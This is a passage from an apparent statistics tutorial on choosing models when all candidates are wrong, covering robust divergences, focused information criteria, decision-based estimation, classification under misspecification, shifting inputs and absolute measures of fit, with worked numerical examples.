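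The last step is to compare the mixture with the best single model on data not used to fit the models or choose the weights. The analyst should keep the mixture if its total lead is more than about 4 nats and at least twice the standard error of that lead, and otherwise use the single model.

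## When KL divergence is the wrong criterion

Stacking gives the analyst more distributions to choose from, but it is still designed to make the KL divergence from the truth small, which is the wrong goal for some purposes. Log loss may put too much weight on rare events, the closest model may give a wrong value for the quantity the analyst needs, or the consequences of acting on a model may have little to do with its log loss. Which model is closest can also change when the inputs change, and even the closest model can fit badly.

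### Outliers

Log loss has no upper limit, so a single event to which a model assigns zero or near-zero probability can outweigh everything the model predicts well.

Suppose 95% of observations come from a standard normal distribution and 5% from a normal with mean 10 and variance 1, perhaps because an instrument sometimes fails. If an analyst fits a single normal, the KL-closest one describes neither group. It has the mean and variance of the whole population, 0.5 and 5.75, so it gives a probability of 0.59 to values between −2 and 2, where 91% of observations fall, and less than 0.001 to values above 8, where almost 5% fall.

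Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2018), in *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria*, argue that many real decisions put less weight on the tails than KL divergence does. In choosing a treatment policy, for example, treating most patients correctly matters more than handling a few extreme cases. For decision-making, they recommend total variation distance, which is half the sum of |p0(x) − q(x)| over all outcomes, where p0 is the true distribution and q is the model. If this distance is at most ε and the decision maker's utility lies between 0 and 1, choosing the action that is best under q instead of p0 loses at most 2ε in expected utility.

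A small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation distance, because the distance is at most the square root of half the divergence. The reverse is not true. If a model assigns zero probability to an event whose true probability is 0.001 and is otherwise accurate, its total variation distance is 0.001 and its KL divergence is infinite.

In the example, a normal with mean 0 and variance 1.04 has a total variation distance of 0.05 from the truth, compared with 0.41 for the KL-closest normal. But its average log loss is 1.54 nats higher, because its loss is about half a nat lower on each ordinary observation and 40 nats higher on each outlier.

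### The density power divergence

Minimizing total variation distance directly requires an estimate of the density p0, which is difficult with more than a few variables. The density power divergence, which the statistician Ayanendranath Basu and others proposed in 1998, avoids this. For a tuning parameter α above zero, it is

∫ [ q^(1+α) − (1 + 1/α) p0 q^α + (1/α) p0^(1+α) ] dx.

The last term does not involve q, so it cancels when an analyst compares models. The rest is the average, under p0, of a loss that the analyst can compute for each observation x:

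∫ q^(1+α) − (1 + 1/α) q(x)^α.

As α approaches zero, the divergence becomes KL divergence. At α = 1, it is the squared distance between the two densities (*Asymptotic Breakdown Point Analysis for a General Class of Minimum Divergence Estimators*, 2023). Some authors write β for the tuning parameter and call the divergence the beta divergence.

For any α above zero, the loss is bounded even for an observation to which the model gives almost no probability. *A Robust Generalization of the Rao Test* (2019) explains that fitting multiplies each observation's influence on the parameters by its density under the model, raised to the power α. With α = 0.5, the closest normal in the example has a mean of almost exactly 0 and a variance of 1.04. An observation at 2 then has 0.38 times the weight of one at the center, and an observation at 10 has about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ times that weight.

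The robust method is less precise when the model is right, because it also gives less weight to ordinary observations in the tails. Its efficiency is the variance of the maximum likelihood estimate divided by the variance of the robust estimate. The table gives the large-sample efficiency for the mean of a normal distribution with known variance, and for two parameters in an example from *Checking the Cumulative Exposure Model* (2026). The example is a life test in which engineers raise the stress on a product in steps and count the failures.

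| α | Normal mean | Life-test parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.996 and 0.998 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.966 and 0.982 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.916 and 0.956 |

An efficiency of 0.80 means that the robust method needs 25% more data for the same precision. According to *Robust and Smooth Estimation of the Extreme Tail Index* (2025), small values of α can give strong protection for a slight loss of efficiency. A value around 0.2 is therefore a reasonable first choice when the analyst suspects a few bad observations.

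A robust fit is useful when the analyst must use a normal distribution and cares mainly about the larger group. If the values near 10 are real and matter, the robust fit is the worst choice, because it treats them as almost impossible. A mixture of two normals would describe both groups. For outliers on either side of the center, Bayesian statisticians have traditionally replaced the normal with a heavier-tailed distribution such as Student's t. Jewson reports that in some regressions even the t distribution's tails are too light for the fit to ignore outliers, which led to proposals for distributions with even heavier tails.

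### Choosing models with a robust score

The same problem affects the choice between models. Choi, Spencer and Dey (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Predictive Model Selection using Bregman Divergence*, replace log loss throughout the selection. Bregman divergences are a family that includes both KL and density power divergence. The method works as follows:

1. Choose a divergence from the family, such as the density power divergence with a particular α, and use the score that belongs to it.
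2. For each model, update the prior on the parameters with this score in place of the log-likelihood.
3. Predict each observation by averaging the model's distributions over the posterior from the other observations.
4. Score those predictions with the same score, and select the model with the best average.

They prove that, as the sample grows, the method selects the model with the member closest to the truth under the chosen divergence. The proof assumes bounded densities, a bounded set of parameter values and a single best model. Steps 2 and 4 have to use the same score. If an analyst fits the models by ordinary Bayesian methods and then ranks them by a robust score, the ranking compares each model's KL-closest member, and the top-ranked model may not be the closest under either divergence.

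In one simulation, 80% of the data come from a standard normal and 20% from a normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. One candidate model is a normal with variance 1 and an adjustable mean. The other is a t distribution with adjustable tails but its center fixed at 3, so it misses the bulk of the data. As the sample grew to 2,000, log loss selected the t distribution more often, while a density power score with α = 0.1 selected the normal more often. Neither is a good model, and a t distribution with an adjustable center would probably have made the choice unnecessary.

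Their second example uses 85 growth rates of the bacterium *Pseudomonas putida* at temperatures from about 0 to 39°C. Log loss favored a curve made of two straight lines over a smooth one by 16.1 nats, with a standard error of 7.7. The three observations that contributed most accounted for 21% of the total absolute difference between the models' scores. The smooth curve scored better at every α above zero that they tried, and at α = 1 the share from the three largest contributions fell to 5.3%.

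The third example concerns cuts and holes in shoe soles, which forensic examiners use to match a print to a shoe. The data are the positions of 625 marks on five soles. Two of the models assume that marks occur only on or next to the parts of the sole that touch the ground. One mark was elsewhere, which led log loss to favor models that ignored the contact surface. All the robust scores favored models that used it.

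The robust ranking is reasonable for describing where most marks fall, but the selected model still assigns almost no probability to one observed mark. An examiner who relied on it could greatly overstate the evidence from a mark in a similarly improbable position. A simple repair is to mix the model with a uniform distribution over the grid's 11,472 positions, giving the uniform distribution 1% of the weight. This would add at most 0.01 nats to the loss on each of the other marks, or about 6 nats in all, and limit the loss on the improbable mark to 14 nats.

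Choi, Spencer and Dey recommend reporting the ranking for several values of α, including zero, and treating any change as sensitivity to the choice of divergence. If the ranking changes, the analyst should decide whether the few observations responsible are errors or part of what the model has to predict. In practice, the integral in the score is hard to calculate when each observation has many dimensions.

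### The wrong value for the quantity of interest

White pointed out that the limit of maximum likelihood under a false model may or may not be correct for a particular quantity of interest. In the bus example, the KL-closest exponential has the correct mean wait. For three other quantities, the table compares estimates from an exponential fitted to 100 waits with estimates that use the share of waits in the sample. The last two columns give the root mean squared error, which combines bias and sampling variation.

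| Quantity | True value | Closest exponential | Error of the fitted exponential | Error of the sample share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of waiting over 5 minutes | 0.5 | 0.368 | 0.134 | 0.050 |
| Chance of waiting over 8 minutes | 0.2 | 0.202 | 0.019 | 0.040 |
| Chance of waiting over 10 minutes | 0 | 0.135 | 0.136 | 0 |

The exponential model has the same divergence from the truth in every row. Yet it estimates the chance of waiting over eight minutes twice as precisely as the sample share does, because its curve happens to cross the true curve near eight minutes. A single ranking of models by divergence cannot reflect this advantage.

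The focused information criterion (FIC) ranks models separately for each quantity. Claeskens and Hjort (2026), in *Focused Information Criteria*, review the method, which grew out of their work in 2003. The analyst names a quantity that has the same meaning in every candidate, called the focus, and estimates

(bias of the model's estimate)² + (variance of the model's estimate)

for each candidate. The lowest total wins. To estimate the bias, the analyst compares the model's value for the focus with the value from a much more flexible reference. The squared difference is too large on average, because the difference itself varies from sample to sample. The analyst therefore subtracts its estimated variance and replaces any negative result with zero.

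Claeskens and Hjort apply FIC to 691 people with type 1 diabetes, 134 of whom had developed serious damage to the retina. The candidates are 32 logistic regressions that include or omit five risk factors. Claeskens and Hjort estimate the risk for four types of men with a high body mass index and pulse rate, who differ in whether they have swelling in the retina and protein in the urine. AIC selects the model with pulse rate and protein in the urine, whatever is being estimated. FIC selects the same model for two of the types. For men with neither sign, it selects a model with body mass index alone and estimates the risk at 13%, while estimates from the 32 models range from 10% to 20%. For men with swelling only, it selects a measure of long-term blood sugar.

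The original FIC assumes that the largest model is true and that the smaller ones differ from it by about as much as sampling error. A later version uses as its reference a nonparametric estimate, which assumes no particular family of distributions, so it suits an analyst who believes that every parametric candidate is false. Claeskens and Hjort use it to compare three ways of estimating the percentiles of birth weight from data on 480 girls born in Oslo. The normal distribution had sizeable bias, while a t distribution with adjustable tails had little bias and did better than reading the percentiles directly from the sample.

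When the only question is whether to add one parameter, FIC and AIC make the same choice in large samples, whatever the focus. An analyst interested in many quantities can weight them and use an averaged FIC. For linear regression, giving equal weight to the expected outcome at each observed input reproduces AIC. AIC therefore suits an analyst who wants good predictions across all the observed cases, while FIC suits one with a narrower question.

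The EPA assessor wants to estimate one quantity, the benchmark dose, which makes it a natural focus for model selection. Claeskens and Hjort cite a similar use of a focused criterion to estimate the minimum effective dose in early clinical trials. But an animal study with five dose groups gives direct estimates of risk only at those doses, so the assessor needs a flexible curve as a reference for estimating bias between them. If that curve is inaccurate, the bias estimates will be too.

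### When the cost of a mistake is not log loss

The closer model can lead to the worse decision. For the river that floods in 5% of years, the model that puts the chance at 10% is closer in KL divergence than the one that puts it at 1%. A flood does damage of 100, and a barrier that prevents it costs 7 a year, so the barrier is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of a flood is above 7%. An owner who trusts the 10% model builds it and pays 7 a year, while an owner who trusts the 1% model does not and loses 5 a year on average. If the barrier cost 3 a year, the 10% model would lead to the better decision.

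Decisions about quantities raise the same problem. Suppose daily demand for a product is uniform between 0 and 10 crates, and a shop pays 5 for each crate left over and 1 for each crate it is short. Given these costs, the best order is the amount that demand falls below on one day in six, or 1.67 crates. The exponential model with the smallest KL divergence from the truth has a mean of 5 and implies an order of 0.91 crates, which raises the average daily cost from 4.17 to 4.34. An exponential model with a mean of 9.14 implies the best order, although its divergence is larger, at 0.457 nats compared with 0.307.

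A shop that has to use the exponential can look for that second model with *integrated estimation*, which picks the parameter value whose implied decision would have cost least on past data. A shop can also use no model and order the amount that past demand fell below on one day in six. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compares these two approaches with maximum likelihood, measuring how much more each decision costs than the best one in large samples. It finds that their ranking depends on how false the model is.

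| Model's misfit compared with sampling error | Lowest extra cost | Highest extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Much smaller | Maximum likelihood | No model |
| Similar | Depends on the problem | Depends on the problem |
| Much larger | No model | Maximum likelihood |

The reason is again the tradeoff between bias and variance. Maximum likelihood uses the data most efficiently if the model is nearly right, but its decisions have the largest bias if the model is wrong. The method without a model has no such bias in large samples but the most variance, and integrated estimation falls between them in both. In simulations of a shop with several products, Lan and colleagues found the same order at the two extremes, and integrated estimation had the lowest extra cost when misfit and sampling error were similar.

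If the amount of misfit is fixed, the bottom row eventually applies as data accumulate. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) proves that the regret of deciding without a model, meaning its loss beyond that of the best decision, tends to zero. Maximum likelihood and integrated estimation have regret that persists, and it is at least as large for maximum likelihood. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, also find that integrated estimation has the advantage under misspecification, but that maximum likelihood can do better when the model is nearly right.

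Some misfit does not harm decisions. Lan and colleagues show that the bias disappears, to a first approximation, if the truth departs from the model in the same direction as a small change in the model's parameters, because maximum likelihood then accounts for the departure by adjusting those parameters.

Better predictions do not always lead to better decisions. *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) simulates a transportation problem in which the true relationship becomes steadily less linear. Decisions based on least squares got worse fastest. A method that trained its model on the cost of the final decisions predicted less accurately than a closely competing method throughout, but it made better decisions when the relationship was nonlinear.

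A model fitted to one decision may be useless for any other. The exponential with a mean of 9.14 gives the right order for these costs but overstates average demand by more than 80%. An analyst who knows the decision should compare candidates by their cost on held-out data. An analyst who publishes a model for many users with different costs has a better reason to keep KL divergence, since a small divergence limits the harm to all of them.

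### Classification

Classification adds a separate difficulty, because a method that aims at the KL-closest model may fail to find it. In Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, the task is to predict a yes-or-no label, and the cost is the share of wrong predictions. The analyst turns each classifier into a probability model by assuming that it errs at the same rate whatever the input. Among these models, the KL-closest one belongs to the classifier with the fewest errors. Bayesian methods still prefer a worse classifier, for the following reason:

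1. The best classifier errs at random on 20% of examples. Describing its errors takes about 0.72 bits per example.
2. The list also contains infinitely many poor classifiers. Each is right on every easy example and guesses on the hard ones. If 70% of examples are hard, each has an error rate of 35%.
3. With so many guessers, one of them will have guessed every hard label in the sample correctly. It appears to make no errors.
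4. Under a prior that declines slowly along the list, singling out this lucky classifier takes about 0.70 bits per example. That is less than 0.72, so it gets the higher posterior probability.

More data don't help, because both penalties grow in proportion to the sample and at each sample size a new classifier fits well by luck. The minimum description length (MDL) method, which selects the shortest combined code for the classifier and the labels, fails in the same way. The error rate can stay as much as 0.16 above the best classifier's. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) adds that MDL eventually finds the best model in a finite list, but may select very bad ones even at fairly large sample sizes.

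Adding mixtures to the list of models would restore convergence to the KL-closest distribution. But Grünwald and Langford point out that the closest mixture may classify worse than the best single classifier. In that case, the KL-closest distribution is the wrong target for classification.

Their remedy works with the error rate directly. The analyst selects the classifier with the lowest sum of

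(error rate on the sample) + √[ (log(1/prior probability) + log n) / 2n ].

In the example, the lucky classifier's total is about 0.49 in large samples, while the best classifier's approaches 0.20, so this rule picks the best one. The rule's error rate provably always converges to that of the best classifier on the list.

### New inputs

KL divergence in regression is an average over the inputs, so the closest model depends on the distribution of the inputs. For the step function with x uniform between −1 and 1, the closest line is 1.5x. At x = 3 the line predicts 4.5 but the true mean is 1, so the extra log loss is 6.1 nats, about 49 times the line's average on the original range. The closest cubic has a smaller divergence than the line on that range, but it predicts about −51 at x = 3.

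If x had been uniform between −3 and 3, the closest line would have been 0.5x. Two laboratories using these two ranges would report slopes that differ by a factor of three, and each would be correct for its own inputs. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives an example in which even the sign of the slope changes. If the true curve is x², the closest line is flat when x is uniform between −1 and 1, but its slope is 1 when x is uniform between 0 and 1, and −1 when x is uniform between −1 and 0.

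*Models as Approximations I* (2014) suggests that separate studies of the same question may estimate different effects because a wrong model's fitted parameters can depend on the distribution of the inputs. It also warns that a narrow range of inputs can hide a misfit, since almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short distance. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) goes further and defines a model as misspecified if its fitted parameters change with the distribution of the inputs.

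The definition suggests checking the model by refitting it to different parts of the input range. For the step function, a line fitted to positive x is flat at 1, and one fitted to negative x is flat at −1. Fits that differ this much are a warning not to use the model on other input ranges.

If the new inputs lie within the old range but in different proportions, the analyst can weight each observation by the density of its input in the new setting divided by its density in the old one. Fitting and scoring models with these weights targets the divergence in the new setting, but the results depend heavily on a few observations if the two settings are very different. Outside the old range there are no observations to weight, so the analyst needs a reason to expect the same relationship there, as Newton had for Kepler's law.

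### Data with no stable closest model

Sometimes the closest model keeps changing even though the analyst keeps recording the same thing. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives two examples of a learner who assumes that a coin has a fixed but unknown chance of heads and estimates it by Laplace's rule, which adds one to each count. In one, the coin alternates between heads and tails, and the estimate tends to 1/2, which misses the pattern but is the best that a fixed chance can do.

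In the other example, the coin gives one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. The share of heads approaches 2/3 at the end of each run of heads and 1/3 at the end of each run of tails, so the learner's estimate never settles. At the start of every run, the learner gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that is not going to appear, and each mistake takes longer to correct than the last.

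Model rankings reverse in the same way. Suppose one model gives heads a probability of 0.4 and another 0.6. After 1,023 tosses, at the end of a run of tails, the 0.4 model leads by 138 nats. After 2,047 tosses, the 0.6 model leads by 277 nats. Because Vuong's test assumes independent observations, it puts the 0.4 model about 11 standard errors ahead after the first 1,023 tosses.

An analyst can detect this by plotting the running difference between two models' total log losses in the order of the data. With independent observations, the plot climbs or falls fairly steadily if one model is closer. Here it swings back and forth, with each swing twice as large as the last.

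The usual remedy is a model that allows for the dependence. A model that gives the last outcome a 99% chance of repeating has an average log loss of about 0.05 nats over the first 1,023 tosses, compared with 0.64 for Laplace's rule. If the analyst can't find such a model, selecting one fixed distribution makes little sense. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* introduces infra-Bayesianism, which represents a hypothesis by a set of distributions and judges each action by its worst expected payoff over the set. This protects against surprises but no longer tries to find the closest distribution.

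### Whether the best model fits at all

A ranking shows which model is closest but not how close it is. Li and Dunson (2016), in *A framework for probabilistic inferences from imperfect models*, propose an absolute measure for each model q:

exp(−n × D(p0||q)).

Li and Dunson call the estimated values D-probabilities. The measure lies between 0 and 1 and does not depend on which other models are on the list. It is the ratio of the likelihood of n observations under the model to their likelihood under the truth, averaged geometrically over repeated samples. For 100 tosses of the fair coin, the measure is 0.13 for the model that gives heads a probability of 0.4, and 0.0002 for the 0.7 model. With a cutoff of 0.01, which they use as an example, only the 0.4 model would be acceptable.

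Since p0 is unknown, the analyst replaces it with a flexible reference model fitted to the same data. For regression, Li and Dunson use a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves. In one simulation, the true curve was 10x⁵ and the candidates were a straight line and a constant. Dividing each candidate's value by the sum of the two gave the line a probability of 1, but both values were close to zero before division, which correctly showed that neither candidate fitted.

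The method depends on the reference, a Gaussian process. In another simulation, the true curve oscillated 15 times over the range of the data, and the Gaussian process missed the oscillation. With 100 observations, the true value of the absolute measure for a constant model is about 1 in 640 million, yet the method reported a good fit. The estimated difference between the two candidates was still accurate, so the failure did not affect their ranking.

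D-probabilities also depend less on the priors for the parameters than ordinary model probabilities do. In a comparison of 256 regressions for ozone levels in Los Angeles, the leading model had an ordinary posterior probability of 0.39 under one standard prior and 0.05 under another. Under the two versions of the D-probability, the leading models had probabilities of 0.07 and 0.09. All the leading models predicted held-out days about equally well, so the small values were more realistic.

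The sample size in the formula makes the standard stricter as data accumulate. For the step function with 1,000 observations, the best polynomial for prediction has degree 23 and an approximation error of 0.013 nats. The formula gives this polynomial an absolute value of about 2 in a million. Li and Dunson think a model should meet a higher standard when there are more data. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know whether the misfit can be detected from the data, but a forecaster would be wrong to reject this polynomial, since no other on the list predicts better. For forecasting, a fixed tolerance in nats per observation is more useful.

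A predictive check can show what is wrong with a model, which neither number does. The analyst simulates many data sets from the fitted model and compares some feature of them with the same feature of the real data. For 100 bus waits, the longest wait averages about 26 minutes under the fitted exponential, but the longest real wait is below ten. The chance that 100 waits from the exponential would all be under ten minutes is about 1 in 2 million.

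The exponential passes a check on the average wait, because maximum likelihood sets its mean to the sample average, and it also passes one on the share of waits over eight minutes. The analyst should therefore check features that matter for the purpose and that the fitting did not fix. In a large sample almost any feature will differ detectably between model and data, so the size of the difference is more informative than its statistical significance.

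A failed check usually points to a better candidate. Here, no wait was longer than ten minutes, which suggests a distribution that stops there. The uniform distribution would easily score best if it were added to the candidates.
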